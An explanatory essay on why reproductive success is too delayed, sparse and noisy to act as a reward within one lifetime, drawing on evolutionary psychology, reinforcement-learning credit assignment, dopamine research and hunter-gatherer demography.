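# Why reproductive outcomes cannot serve as a learning signal within one lifetime

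## Fitness, reward and the argument against learning from offspring

Natural selection favours animals that leave more descendants, but animals seem to learn mostly from more immediate things, such as food, warmth, pain and company, rather than from their own breeding record. A common explanation from evolutionary psychology, the study of the mind as a product of natural selection, is that reproductive results arrive too late, too rarely and too mixed up with other causes for one individual to learn much from them, so selection had to supply signals that come sooner. The psychologist Leda Cosmides and the anthropologist John Tooby gave this explanation its best-known form in a series of chapters between 1987 and 1994. Computer programs that learn by trial and error face a similar difficulty when they get feedback only at the end of a long task.

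### Fitness as a property of designs

Natural selection happens when individuals differ in heritable ways that affect how many offspring they leave. Variants that lead to more offspring become more common from one generation to the next. Biologists often call an inherited variant, such as a thicker coat or a stronger liking for sugar, a design. Fitness is a design's expected, or long-run average, contribution to later generations. *Adaptiveness and Adaptation* (Symons, 1990) takes this point from the biologist Alan Grafen. An animal's fitness is the number of young that animals of its design would produce on average, so if it happens to raise six, six is one noisy sample of that average.

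Differences in the number of offspring can mislead even a careful observer. Symons gives the example of fever. If fever helps mammals fight infection, the animals with the highest fevers may still have fewer offspring than animals with none, because the animals with none never caught the disease. Comparing offspring counts would then wrongly suggest that fever is harmful. Symons adds that a trait can correlate with breeding success merely because both depend on some third factor, and that differences too small for a researcher to detect can matter a great deal over evolutionary time. He was warning colleagues who hoped to study adaptation by measuring how many children people have. Those colleagues could at least compare individuals across a population, whereas an animal that tried to learn from its own young would have a sample of one.

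Selection works despite the noise because it depends on averages over many lives. Suppose carriers of one design leave an average of 2.02 surviving offspring and carriers of its rival leave 2.00. Nobody could identify the better design from a handful of families. In a large population, though, the ratio of the first design to the second grows by 1 per cent each generation. If the first design starts with one carrier for every hundred of its rival's, after 500 generations it has about 145 for every hundred (1.01 to the power of 500).

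### Reward and the problem of assigning credit

In theories of learning, a reward is a signal inside the learner that strengthens or weakens the behaviour that led to it, rather than an object such as a biscuit, as in everyday speech. Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, argue that every reward signal in animals originates within the animal, even when an outside object triggers it, and that food motivates a hungry animal more than a full one. The signal also depends on the species. Cosmides and Tooby (1987) point out in *From Evolution to Behavior* that nothing smells bad in itself; the smell of faeces attracts dung flies.

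Psychologists call an animal's innate rewards, which evolved because they affect reproductive success, primary rewards. A secondary reward starts as a neutral event and becomes rewarding because it has reliably come before a primary one, as the sound of a tin opener does for a cat. Singh and colleagues match the two kinds to parts of reinforcement learning, the branch of computer science in which a program learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. Primary reward corresponds to the reward that the programmer supplies, and secondary reward corresponds to the value function, an estimate of how much future reward to expect from a given state. A learner with a good value function can tell whether it has moved to a better or worse state before any reward arrives.

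Psychologists took some time to work out which rewards are primary and which are learned. Clark Hull's influential theory traced all motivation to a few primary drives, among them hunger, thirst, sex and the avoidance of pain, and to whatever an animal had learned to associate with them. Curiosity did not fit this theory. Under some conditions hungry rats would explore an unfamiliar place before eating, and monkeys would press a bar for a chance to look out of a window. On Hull's account exploration should become rewarding only after many pairings with food or safety, yet children explore very soon after birth. Learned rewards also fade unless the primary reward keeps following them, and the appeal of exploring did not fade. Singh and colleagues conclude that evolution built curiosity in. The fading also means that any learned reward depends on repeated pairings with the primary reward behind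 it.

Credit assignment is the task of working out which earlier actions deserve credit or blame for a later result. Marvin Minsky named the problem in 1961. A chess player who loses after forty moves knows that something went wrong, but the loss doesn't show which move was bad. In reinforcement learning, one complete game is called an episode, and the horizon of a move is the number of steps, or the time, between it and the end of the episode. A signal given only for winning or losing is an outcome reward, and it is sparse, meaning that it is zero at nearly every step.

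The number of behaviour sequences that might explain an outcome grows quickly with time. Tooby and Cosmides (1992), in *The Psychological Foundations of Culture*, imagine an animal that picks one of 100 behaviours every minute. There are 10,000 possible sequences after two minutes and a trillion after six. (By the same arithmetic, there are 10¹²⁰ after an hour.) They use the figures to show how hard it is to choose what to do, but a learner that had only the final result would face the same number of possible sequences when it tried to work out which behaviours had produced that result.

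A chess player largely overcomes this problem by playing many games. The player learns which positions often precede a loss, and can then learn from reaching one without waiting for checkmate. In principle, an animal could likewise learn which conditions in youth tend to precede having many grandchildren, and treat those conditions as rewards. But each life provides only one such outcome to learn from, or a few if each breeding attempt counts separately.

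### Two searches at once

Selection and learning both keep what works and drop what doesn't. Selection changes how common each design is in a population over generations, without any individual having to change, whereas learning changes what one individual does. An animal that learns only from events in its own life is a lifetime learner. When it dies, its habits are lost, except for any that others have copied, but its young inherit the machinery with which it learned.

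Natural selection and learning are connected through the mechanisms that produce behaviour. Cosmides and Tooby argue in their 1987 chapter that natural selection cannot select behaviour directly; it can only favour these mechanisms, which cause behaviour within an individual's lifetime. A child can learn which bush has sweet berries, for example, but finds sweetness pleasant because of selection on the child's ancestors.

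Singh and colleagues formalize this as one search nested inside another. An agent with a fixed way of learning receives a reward function r from a set of candidates. It spends its life in an environment drawn at random from some range, learning to collect as much r as it can. A fitness function F then scores the history h of observations and actions from that life. The best reward function is the r with the highest expected score E[F(h)], averaged over environments and lives. The outer search, which plays the part of selection, ranks the candidates by F, regardless of how much r each agent collected, so r need not resemble F. Whether an animal ought to find offspring rewarding depends on which r scores highest for a given kind of learner in a given range of environments.

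### The argument

Cosmides and Tooby (1994), in *Origins of domain specificity*, consider a mind that begins life with only general methods of learning, which it uses for food, mates, predators and speech alike. Such a mind would have to learn by trial and error, which requires a definition of error. But errors have little in common. Having sex with a sibling is an error, and so is refusing to help one when helping is easy. Being within a lion's reach is also an error. A learner that somehow discovered it should avoid sex with relatives would go badly wrong if it generalised and avoided relatives altogether.

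All these errors lower fitness, so a general learner could use fitness as its measure of success if it could observe how its decisions affect fitness. Tooby and Cosmides deny in their 1992 chapter that it can, calling that effect "inherently unobservable by the individual". The objection that errors differ from one area of life to another therefore depends on the objection that individuals cannot observe how their decisions affect fitness.

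In their 1987 chapter, Cosmides and Tooby imagine a learner with a single rule, which is to choose whatever will result in more grandoffspring by the end of its life. This simplifies inclusive fitness, which also includes an individual's effects on the reproduction of its relatives. They then ask whether the learner should eat fruit or faeces. A person who eats fruit and ends up with five grandchildren cannot know whether the other diet would have led to eight. Watching the neighbours helps a little, but they differ in many ways besides diet, and the watcher would have to wait two generations for the results. It is also unclear why anyone would run the dangerous experiments for others to watch, since people who did so would leave fewer descendants than the watchers. A miscarriage is similarly hard to learn from. Even if incest caused it, the mother has lived through many other events that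 might have caused it, and nothing about the loss shows that the father's identity was the cause.

Natural selection avoids these difficulties because it requires no inference. In their 1994 chapter, Cosmides and Tooby write that it "counts up" the results of rival designs over millions of individuals and thousands of generations, a figure of speech for the better design becoming more common. As a result, an animal can inherit a response to a link it could never have discovered. People can be wary of snakes without having watched anyone die of a bite, and can feel no desire for the siblings they grew up with even if they know nothing about the effects of inbreeding. Cosmides and Tooby also give the example of how much to help a brother, which is perhaps the hardest to learn.

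Put in order, and extended to cover reward, the argument has six steps.

1. Learning within a life needs results that the learner can tie to its own earlier actions.
2. Reproductive outcomes (a birth, a child who reaches adulthood, a grandchild) come late.
3. They are few.
4. They are confounded: the effect of any one action comes mixed with the effects of other causes that go along with it.
5. So a lifetime learner cannot assign credit from reproductive outcomes.
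6. So selection must install proximal rewards, meaning rewards that something soon and frequent sets off, such as a sweet taste, and that had a link with fitness in the past.

Cosmides and Tooby do not set out the argument this way, and they support some steps better than others. They emphasize delay most, calling it "perhaps the major problem" in 1987, and give their best examples for confounding. The small number of outcomes is mostly implicit in their remarks about how short one individual's experience is. None of the chapters measures how much an animal could learn from its offspring. The case rests on thought experiments, and vivid ones like the choice of diet are easy cases because an animal can tell the two options apart by smell in a second.

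The wording of the 1994 chapter also shifts, from calling the links between behaviour and fitness "not observable during a single lifetime" to calling them "often not observable" two pages later. The second version is more defensible, because births and child deaths are observable even though nobody sees how much a particular decision contributed to them. Steps 2 to 4 are therefore claims of degree about how poorly the outcome indicates that contribution, and the degree may vary with the species and the kind of decision. Cosmides and Tooby allow for this when they grant that a learning system may pick up some of the regularities, though they think many others can be picked up only by selection.

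Step 2 also involves a trade-off. A learner could shorten its wait by counting births instead of grandchildren, but births are a worse guide to fitness because a parent can have many babies and lose most of them. Any signal early enough to learn from easily is likely to differ somewhat from what selection acts on.

### What the argument was for, and the reply

Cosmides and Tooby were arguing against what they called the Standard Social Science Model. Tooby and Cosmides (2015) still described its central mistake much as before, as the belief that the mind consists mainly of general-purpose learning and reasoning, with no circuits specialised by content. In 1987 they proposed that either all innate mechanisms are general, in which case they do not track fitness at all, or some are specialised for the problems that ancestral hunter-gatherers faced. Since the second possibility requires only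 some specialised mechanisms, the argument, if it works, rules out only a mind made entirely of general learning.

Evolutionary psychologists have often wanted to establish more than that. Samuels (1998), in *Evolutionary Psychology and the Massive Modularity Hypothesis*, describes the stronger view that innate, specialised mechanisms make up most or perhaps all of the mind. Refuting the blank slate does not establish this view, since many kinds of mind are possible between the two. Nettle and Scott-Phillips (2023) similarly distinguish taking an evolutionary view of the mind from the further claim, which they attribute to Cosmides and Tooby, that psychological mechanisms are specialised as a direct result of genetic evolution. A reader can therefore accept steps 1 to 5 and remain undecided about how many specialised mechanisms people have.

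The psychologist Kevin MacDonald took an intermediate position in 1991, when he argued for "evolved motive dispositions". Chiappe and MacDonald (2003) use that idea to defend general learning in *The Evolution of Domain-General Mechanisms in Intelligence and Learning*. They concede that humans could not have evolved as nothing but general problem solvers, because a blank mind would have no goals and no way to tell when it had reached one. They propose that evolution supplies the goals and leaves most of the means open. A hungry child can cry for its mother, copy someone who has found food, stumble on a trick that works, or make a plan, and it knows it has succeeded when its hunger eases. Hunger also narrows the range of possible behaviours, because the child tries things that have fed it before. They think there are many such motives, including ones for safety, status, love and a sense of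 accomplishment.

They give two reasons for thinking that selection would favour this arrangement. First, the climate of the Pleistocene, the period in which humans evolved, swung unpredictably, sometimes within decades, so fixed answers to old problems would not have been enough. Second, other animals solve problems that their ancestors never met. The biologist Bernd Heinrich hung meat from a perch on a long string, and some of his ravens worked out how to pull up a length with the beak, trap it under a foot and pull again. Each movement may well be innate, but the ravens combined them in a new sequence to get meat, a reward their ancestors also sought.

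Tooby and Cosmides had anticipated this reply. They wrote in 1992 that it is not enough to add "a few drives" to a general-purpose system so that the animal doesn't starve. The animal would still fail to defend its mate, help its relatives or forage efficiently, and other species have specialised equipment for all of these. This is an argument against a short list of drives, but Chiappe and MacDonald's list is long. The two sides are also closer than their rhetoric suggests, because Cosmides and Tooby count an inborn taste preference as specialised innate knowledge. By their standards, a mind with general learning and many evolved rewards has specialised parts.

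Researchers still disagree about how much a learner can work out when it has a goal but must find the means. It can probably learn a lot about finding food when hungry, because a meal follows the search within minutes or hours, and it can try again the same day. Learning to avoid incest is harder, because nothing soon afterwards shows that anything went wrong unless selection has made the act itself unpleasant. In that case the aversion already discourages incest, and little is left to learn.

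### Why step 6 needs more than step 5

The reply from MacDonald's side comes closest to step 6, but step 6 does not follow from step 5 alone. An animal that cannot learn from its offspring might still not need rewards, because it might not need to learn. A newly hatched herring gull pecks at the red dot on its parent's beak, and the parent responds by bringing up food. Cosmides and Tooby describe this as a simple inherited program that runs from cue to action. Selection can also give an animal a judgement, such as caution around snakes, or an inherited estimate of which situations are good to be in, which amounts to an unlearned value function. Proximal rewards are useful where the right action varies too much from place to place for selection to fix it in advance, but the sign of success stays the same.

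That sign has to exist, which means some event must come soon and often enough to learn from and must have gone along with higher fitness over many generations. Cosmides and Tooby stress in the 1994 chapter that only lasting conditions can produce a complex adaptation, because temporary pressures reverse before much change has accumulated. If there was no dependable sign for some decision, no reward would evolve for it even if step 5 were true of it, and the animal would make that decision badly. Suitable variants must also have arisen, because selection can only favor the best of the designs that occur.

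The fact that animals have proximal rewards is also weak evidence for step 5, the claim that they could not have learned from reproductive outcomes. Even if the members of some species could eventually learn a good diet from the survival of their young, selection might still favour an inborn taste for the right foods, because an animal born with that taste avoids the harmful mistakes a learner has to make first. Cosmides and Tooby made this point about food in 1987, arguing that an individual who already knew what to avoid would have the advantage even if trial and error could work. Support for step 5 has to come from how late, few and confounded the reproductive outcomes are.

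The six steps do not guarantee that a proximal reward will keep serving fitness. Cosmides and Tooby write of goals that "are (or once were)" correlated with fitness, because the correlation held in the environments where selection took place and may not hold in others. Symons gives the example of the human taste for sugar, which he counts as an adaptation whether or not it benefits people today.

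## Delay between an action and its reproductive result

Reproductive outcomes come late, and how late depends on both the outcome and the action. A woman who conceives will know in about nine months whether she has a living baby, but will wait some twenty years to find out whether that baby becomes a parent. If the action is something she did as a girl, such as what she ate at ten, even her first birth is about a decade away.

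### The human timetable

Researchers usually estimate when people had children in the distant past from recent hunter-gatherers, who are an imperfect guide but the nearest available. Davison and Gurven (2021), in *Human uniqueness?*, compiled ages at childbirth for several such groups, including the Ache, Agta, Hadza, Hiwi and !Kung. According to the summary of their data in *Menopause Averted a Midlife Energetic Crisis With Help From Older Dependent Children*, a 2026 simulation study, women in these five populations have their first child at about 20, further children about 3.1 years apart, and their last between 36 and 42, with a median of about 38. According to *Growth pattern from birth to adulthood in African pygmies of known age*, women among the Baka, foragers in central Africa, have their first child slightly earlier, at a median age of about 18, and Baka men seem to become fathers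 from about 20.

Adding one generation's schedule to the next gives rough ages for the arrival of grandchildren.

| Event | Woman's age | Years since her first conception |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First birth | 20 | under 1 |
| Second birth | 23 | 4 |
| Last birth | 38 | 19 |
| First child has a first child | 40 | 21 |
| Last child has a first child | 58 | 39 |
| Last child has a last child | 76 | 57 |

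The last three rows assume that daughters follow their mother's schedule, but real families will vary by several years either way. With the Baka ages, a woman's first grandchild comes when she is 36 through a daughter and 38 through a son.

A woman has usually finished having children by the time she becomes a grandmother, or has perhaps five years left. She has already made most of her decisions about whom to have children with, how young to start and how far apart to space the births. Men can father children for longer, so a grandfather might have more opportunity to use what he has learned. The full count of grandchildren takes longer still. *Reading hominin life history in fossil bones and teeth* puts the modal maximum lifespan of hunter-gatherers at 68 to 79 years, depending on the population. The learner that Cosmides and Tooby imagined, which tries to maximise its grandoffspring by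 the end of its life, would learn the total at about the time it died. Most would not live that long, since Davison and Gurven found that only 33 per cent of hunter-gatherers survive to complete their potential fertility.

Grandparents still make decisions, such as how much food to give to which grandchild. *The importance of elders* (2022) extends the usual measure of how strongly selection acts at each age to include what older people pass on to younger relatives. A grandmother of 40 with decades ahead of her could in principle learn something about feeding grandchildren from watching some of them thrive, but she could not use what she learned to choose a different father for her own children.

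A learner could also use an earlier outcome. A mother is about 25 when she knows whether her first child has survived to age five, and she can still bear children for about thirteen more years. Delay is therefore a much stronger objection to learning from grandchildren than to learning from the survival of infants.

### Delays of seconds

Laboratory animals often struggle to learn when a reward is delayed by a few seconds. However, John B. Watson found that rats learned to dig through sawdust for food just as easily when he made them wait for the food after digging. In *A Quantitative Investigation of the Delay-of-Reinforcement Gradient*, a Yale study from the 1940s, Perin remarked that earlier experiments disagreed strikingly about how much a delay harmed learning.

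A likely reason is that a waiting rat may immediately smell the food or see a place where it has eaten before, and these cues can act as secondary rewards. G. Robert Grice tested this idea in 1948 with rats that had to choose between black and white. When he kept the cues following both choices the same, a delay of even a few seconds severely slowed learning. When cues already linked with food immediately followed the right choice, the rats learned faster.

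Later work has mostly confirmed that delay slows learning when nothing fills the gap between action and reward. In *Hippocampal lesions facilitate instrumental learning with delayed reinforcement but induce impulsive choice*, rats pressed a lever for food that came either at once or after a delay of up to 20 seconds. Intact rats learned more slowly with the delay. Rats with damage to the hippocampus, a brain region involved in memory, were less impaired by it. If forgetting were the only problem, the damage should have made them more impaired. Intact rats may spend the delay forming associations between the food and their surroundings, which then compete with the association between the food and the lever.

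A delay before a choice impairs accuracy less than a delay between the choice and its reward. In one experiment, cebus monkeys chose between two visual stimuli, one of them correct, while the experimenters gradually lengthened the delays to between 32 and 128 seconds. The monkeys made almost no errors when the delay came before the stimuli appeared and the reward immediately followed the choice. When the same delay came between the choice and the reward, their error rate reached 36 per cent, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

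An animal can nevertheless keep up a habit despite a delay that would have prevented it from learning the habit. Costa and Boakes (2007), in *Maintenance of responding when reinforcement becomes delayed*, trained some rats to press a lever for immediate food, then introduced a 20-second delay, and the rats kept pressing. Other rats had the delay from the start and pressed little throughout. So immediate reward can establish behaviour that continues when the reward is later delayed. Step 6 of the argument, the claim that selection must install nearer rewards, needs those rewards to do roughly this, though the rats still got food after 20 seconds, while a parent gets no grandchild for twenty years.

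### Taste aversion

Rats that fall ill after drinking something new will avoid its taste, even when the illness comes much later than any reward in the lever experiments. Garcia, Ervin and Koelling showed this in 1966 by giving rats sweet water and then, after various delays, injecting them with a drug that causes sickness. Garcia (1981) recalled that delays of up to 30 minutes had little effect on the strength of the aversion. Two journals rejected the paper, which contradicted the belief that learning requires an action and its consequence to come close together.

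The exception is narrow, because rats readily connect illness with a taste but are poor at connecting it with a light or a sound. Ignoring most of what happened in the last half hour leaves a rat with far fewer possible causes to consider. It also discounts familiar tastes. Some psychologists have proposed that a rat that drinks something and feels well gradually learns that the drink is safe, and that this learning is why the aversion is weaker after longer delays. If so, a rat that drinks a solution twice before one poisoning should learn a weaker aversion than a rat that has only the second drink, and it does. One harmless drink also makes a rat less prone to learn an aversion to that taste for at least three weeks.

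Taste aversion is evidence against a general rule that animals cannot learn across delays of more than a few seconds. It suggests that animals can learn across longer delays when they have fewer possible causes to consider, and that natural selection can narrow the possibilities when the cause is nearly always of one kind, as food is for illness. A low number of grandchildren could result from diet, a mate's health, the spacing of births, a quarrel with relatives, or almost anything else an adult does, so it is hard to see which cues selection could have picked out in advance. The delay is also far longer, since twenty years is about 350,000 times as long as half an hour.

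A rat can connect sickness to food it ate unusually long before. Even then, it learns from the sickness, a punishment that arrives within minutes or hours of eating, rather than from a reproductive outcome.

### Carrying credit backwards

Reinforcement-learning researchers have a few standard ways of handling delay, and theories of animal learning use some of them too. One is discounting, which multiplies the value of a reward by a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, for each step the learner has to wait. A reward r due in n steps is therefore worth γⁿr now.

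With a discount factor of 0.999 per day, a reward keeps 97 per cent of its weight after a month, 76 per cent after nine months and half after 693 days. If a girl makes a decision at 15 and her first grandchild arrives when she is 40, the delay is 25 years, or 9,131 days, and the weight falls to 0.999 to the power of 9,131, which is about 0.00011.

The signal's faintness matters more because other actions compete for credit. This is easiest to see with an eligibility trace, a fading record of what the learner has recently done or encountered. Each action sets its own trace to 1, and the trace then shrinks by a fixed proportion at every step. When a reward arrives, each action gets credit in proportion to what remains of its trace. If traces keep 0.999 of their strength each day, something the grandmother did on the day before the birth gets more than 9,000 times as much credit as her decision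 at 15.

If a woman's memory traces of her past actions faded more slowly, the traces of the actions that led to a grandchild would last longer, but so would those of everything else she did in those years. With no fading at all, the grandchild's birth would give equal credit to everything she had done since she was 15. *Mesolimbic dopamine ramps reflect environmental timescales* describes the same dilemma for animals that search their memories for the causes of a reward. An animal that forgets quickly cannot find distant causes, and one that remembers for too long forms illusory associations.

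A learned value function offers a way to avoid these long traces. In the version called temporal-difference learning, V(s) is the function's current estimate for state s, with future rewards discounted. When the learner moves from state s to state s′ and receives reward r, it computes an error,

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s),

and shifts V(s) by some fraction α of δ. If the new state is better than expected, δ is positive and the old state rises in value. The learner only ever compares neighbouring states, so it never has to remember an action from years ago, and credit moves back along the chain one link at a time.

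Value moves back only one link per pass, so learning takes repetition. In a simple example, a chain has three states (choosing a mate, having a child, having a grown child) and ends with a grandchild, which gives a reward of 1. Learning is easiest with no discounting and an α of 1, which makes each correction complete. All the values start at zero. On the first pass, only "having a grown child" changes, rising to 1 when the grandchild arrives. Choosing a mate gains nothing, because the next state was still worth zero when the learner reached it. "Having a child" rises to 1 on the second pass, and "choosing a mate" on the third. With an α of 0.1, choosing a mate needs 27 passes to reach half its proper value. If each state lasted only a day, a 25-year chain would have about 9,000 links and would need about as many passes, even with α at 1.

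A rat can run a maze 27 times, but a woman goes from choosing a mate to having a first grandchild only once. Each further child begins another, overlapping pass that finishes even later. A long eligibility trace would give the choice of mate some credit after a single pass, but it would give the same credit to everything else she did at that age. To separate the effects of these actions, she would need many repetitions in which her choices varied.

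If grandchildren are the only primary reward, the earlier links in the chain have no learned value until the first grandchild is born, so the learner would spend its first forty years without guidance. Some links, such as nursing, foraging and calming an infant, repeat often enough for their values to be learned, but only if each short chain of actions ends in a reward, such as relief when the infant stops crying. Natural selection can provide such rewards.

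### Dopamine and the time between rewards

Some brain cells release dopamine, a chemical messenger, in response to rewards and to cues that predict them. For about thirty years the leading theory has been that bursts of dopamine carry the error δ from temporal-difference learning. If so, the brain passes credit back through a series of intermediate states, as in the chain above.

Jeong, Taylor and colleagues (2022), in *Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations*, challenged this theory with eleven tests in mice, using a light-based sensor to measure dopamine in the nucleus accumbens, a region central to reward learning. The tests most relevant to the passing of credit examined the time between a cue and its reward. Temporal-difference learning implies that the dopamine response should move gradually backwards from just before the reward to the cue. The researchers saw no such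 movement, only a growing response to the cue. When one cue predicted a second, which predicted sugar water, the responses to both rose together at first, whereas step-by-step learning should have strengthened the response to the second cue before the first. The researchers also suppressed dopamine between the second cue and the reward. Under the standard theory, this should have prevented learning, but every mouse learned.

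Jeong and colleagues propose that animals work backwards from a reward. When something important happens, the animal searches its memory for cues that preceded it more often than chance would predict. It then uses Bayes' rule, p(r|c) = p(c|r) × p(r)/p(c), where c is the cue and r the reward, to convert the share of rewards preceded by the cue into the share of cues followed by a reward.

A learner of this kind would not need intermediate states, so it would not have to pass credit through thousands of links. It would still need memories that last as long as the delay, and enough rewards to distinguish a cue that regularly precedes them from one that preceded a reward by chance. A woman with her first grandchild has had only one such reward.

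Qian, Burrell and colleagues (2025) defend the standard theory in *Prospective contingency explains behavior and dopamine signals during associative learning*. They trained mice on an odour that preceded water 75 per cent of the time, then added extra water between trials. When the extra water came without warning, the mice licked less in anticipation after the odour, and the dopamine response to it fell. When a different odour signalled the extra water, anticipatory licking persisted and dopamine fell much less. This difference conflicts with the backward-looking model, but temporal-difference learning can account for it if it also represents the time between trials. Jeong and colleagues had conceded that they could not rule out every such version of the theory, because researchers can choose which states the model includes.

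Reproductive outcomes are rare, but over a certain range, animals that get fewer rewards in a given time learn just as much (Burke, Taylor and colleagues, 2026, *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*). Thirsty mice heard a quarter-second tone and got a drop of sugar water about a second later. They needed 176 trials before they began licking in response to the tone when trials were 30 seconds apart, 94 at one minute, 16.7 at five minutes and 8.8 at ten minutes. Total training time was about the same in all four groups, so mice learned roughly ten times as much from each reward when rewards came ten times less often.

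The researchers tested several simpler explanations. Mice given only six trials a day, one minute apart, learned as slowly as those given fifty. Filling the ten-minute gaps with other tones did not slow learning. Rewarding only half the tones, which doubled the time between rewards, halved the number of rewards the mice needed to learn. With shocks instead of sugar water, tripling the interval cut the number of shocks needed to a third.

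Animals can learn more from each reward when rewards are rarer, so the rarity of births does not by itself rule out learning from them. If learning per reward kept rising in proportion to the interval between rewards, a parent might learn a great deal from one or two births. But the proportion already failed at an interval of one hour, where mice needed 3.6 trials instead of the predicted 1.3, and births three years apart are about 27,000 times more widely spaced. The mice also had to learn about only one conspicuous tone, which is much easier than finding which actions led to a birth.

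Burke and colleagues varied the time between rewards and kept the delay from tone to reward fixed. In reproduction, both intervals are long. An earlier meta-analysis, which conflicts with their theory, suggested that the speed of learning depends on the time between cue-reward pairings divided by the time from cue to reward. *Learning depends on the information conveyed by temporal relationships between events* (Balsam, Simpson and colleagues, 2024) defends a related view, that animals learn according to how much information a cue gives about when the reward will come. In one of Jeong and colleagues' tests, increasing the delay from three seconds to nine left the dopamine response to the cue almost unchanged, but they point out that nine seconds was still short compared with the gap between trials.

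The ratio of the time between outcomes to the delay before each outcome was 48 for the mice with a minute between trials and 480 for those with ten minutes. It is roughly 4 for conception and birth, where the delay is nine months and births are about three years apart. It is about 0.15 for choosing a mate and having a first grandchild, where the delay is about 21 years and each child starts a family about three years after the previous one.

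## Too few births and too much chance

Even if a woman could see the results of all her choices at once, she would have only a handful of births to learn from. The anthropologist Pennington's averages for births per woman in various hunter-gatherer groups run from 2.6 to 8.0, with a median of about 4.3, according to *Habitat suitability and the genetic structure of human populations*. The highest average in *Human uniqueness?*, which covers ten small-scale societies, is 9.2, among the Tsimane of Bolivia, who grow crops as well as hunt and gather.

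Many of these children die young. Gurven and Kaplan (2007), in *Longevity Among Hunter-Gatherers*, compared death records from peoples who had little or no modern medicine. An average of 57 per cent of hunter-gatherer children reached 15, from 45 per cent among the Agta of the Philippines to 66 per cent among the Ache of Paraguay. Among peoples who combine foraging with farming, the average was 64 per cent. Newer figures look similar. *Alcohol consumption, life history and extinction risk among Raute hunter–gatherers from Nepal* reports a life expectancy at birth of 27.6 years for females and 21.1 for males, compared with 21 to 37 years across Gurven and Kaplan's five hunter-gatherer groups.

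With 4.3 births and 57 per cent survival, a woman who lives through her childbearing years has about 2.5 children who reach 15. This number cannot stay far above two for long, because in a stable population each adult female has on average two offspring that live to adulthood. (All ten societies in *Human uniqueness?* were growing.) The same is true even of cod, which lay millions of eggs. Members of a fertile species therefore have a large sample of early outcomes, such as hatching, but no larger a sample of offspring that survive to breed.

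### Luck and lasting differences

Two women who make the same choices can have very different numbers of children if one dies of a fever at 22 and the other lives to 60. Steiner and Tuljapurkar (2012) argued in *Neutral theory for life histories and individual variability in fitness components* that even large differences in lifespan and reproductive success need not reflect heritable differences in fitness.

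Van Daalen and Caswell (2017), in *Lifetime reproductive output*, modelled how much the number of births per lifetime would vary by chance alone, in populations where all women of the same age have the same probabilities of dying and of giving birth. With the rates of the Hadza, foragers in Tanzania, a newborn girl goes on to have 3.13 births on average, with a variance (the average squared distance from the mean) of 11.30. With Ache rates, the mean is 4.48 and the variance 17.23. These variances are 3.6 and 3.8 times what they would be if births followed a Poisson distribution, which describes events that happen independently at a steady average rate and has a variance equal to its mean.

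About four-fifths of the variance in both groups comes from how long the women live. The rest comes from whether a woman happens to have a baby in a particular year. Steiner and Tuljapurkar left this out by treating fertility at each age as a fixed quantity, so if a quarter of 26-year-olds give birth, every 26-year-old in their model has a quarter of a baby. The omission matters a little for foragers and a great deal for rich countries today, where nearly all women live through their childbearing years and about 99 per cent of the variance comes from whether they happen to give birth each year.

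Much of the variation in the number of births among foragers comes from girls who die before they have any children, so it is irrelevant to an adult learner. If 57 per cent of Hadza girls reach 15 and none gives birth earlier, van Daalen and Caswell's figures imply that those who reach 15 have about 5.5 births on average, with a variance of about 6.9. That variance is only about a quarter larger than that of a Poisson distribution with the same mean. For the Ache, with 66 per cent survival, the excess is about a half.

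The number of children can vary more among men than among women. *Bateman's principles and human sex roles* (Brown, Laland and Borgerhoff Mulder, 2009) compared the variance for each sex in 18 populations. Male variance ranged from 0.79 to 4.75 times female variance, with the highest ratio among the Dogon of Mali. The two were about equal in monogamous societies, and male variance was usually larger in polygynous ones. A man is also less sure than a woman which children are his.

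Researchers disagree about how much of the spread in family size reflects lasting differences between people. In *Pluck or luck*, Snyder and Ellner (2018) let individuals differ in traits that affect their expected number of offspring. They found that luck still usually accounted for most of the variance, both in theoretical models and in two case studies. Hernandez, Ellner and colleagues have since divided the variance among different forms of luck for many kinds of plants and animals.

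Bonnet and Postma (2016) disputed several papers, including Steiner and Tuljapurkar's, that argued that biologists rarely need lasting differences between individuals to explain the spread in reproductive outcomes. They pointed out that selection can act only on lasting differences, and can produce adaptation only if those differences pass to the next generation. Snyder and Ellner's results also suggest caution about concluding that such differences are absent. When luck produces most of the variance, a model without trait differences will fit the data nearly as well as one with them, so its good fit is weak evidence that individuals are the same.

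Some Hadza seem to be lastingly more successful at reproducing than others, as Blurton-Jones (2015) concluded. *SI for chapter 13. The outcome variables*, a statistical supplement to a study of the Hadza, reports that women who had more births than others in their early twenties tended to have more in their late twenties too (a correlation of 0.34). Correlations between more distant periods were less consistent, and births in a woman's late teens did not predict births in her early twenties. But Blurton-Jones also noted that an infection can wipe out a thriving family within a couple of years.

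This dispute matters less to a lifetime learner than to a biologist. Lifelong good health may give a woman more children, but she didn't choose it, so she can learn little about her choices from the size of her family. She could avoid this problem by comparing her own children with one another, since her lasting traits are much the same for all of them. That would remove the effect of lasting differences between women but not luck, and the more the outcomes depend on luck, the more children she would need.

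### How many lives a comparison needs

Statisticians have a standard way to calculate how large a sample a comparison needs. Suppose one option gives a woman 2 surviving children on average, another gives her 2.2, and both counts follow a Poisson distribution.

1. The variances are 2 and 2.2, the same as the means.
2. If n women live under each option, the difference between the two averages has a variance of (2 + 2.2)/n. Its square root is the standard error, the typical size of the error in the measured difference.
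3. Researchers usually accept a 5 per cent risk of finding a difference that isn't there and want an 80 per cent chance of finding one that is. For that, the true difference has to be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors.
4. Setting 0.2 equal to 2.80 × √(4.2/n) gives n = 2.80² × 4.2/0.2², or about 820 women per option.

For a gain of 1 per cent, the second average is 2.02 and n is about 79,000. The required sample is inversely proportional to the square of the difference, so detecting an effect a tenth as large takes about a hundred times as many lives.

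A learner might do better by treating each birth as a separate result. Suppose 57 per cent of children reach 15 under one option and 62.7 per cent under the other, again a gain of 10 per cent. A single birth has only two possible results, so its variance is p(1 − p), where p is the chance of survival. The two variances are 0.245 and 0.234, and the same formula gives

n = 7.85 × (0.245 + 0.234)/0.057² ≈ 1,160 births per option.

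That equals the lifetime births of about 270 women who average 4.3 each. A gain of 1 per cent would require about 118,000 births per option.

Real variance differs from the Poisson figure, and the formula can account for it. When the two options have about the same variance, n is roughly 15.7 × I/g², where g is the proportional gain and I is the variance divided by the square of the mean. Biologists call I the opportunity for selection, or Crow's index, because it sets an upper limit on how fast selection could raise fitness if all the variance were genetic. Van Daalen and Caswell give an I of 1.15 for the Hadza and 0.86 for the Ache, compared with 0.5 for a Poisson count with a mean of 2.

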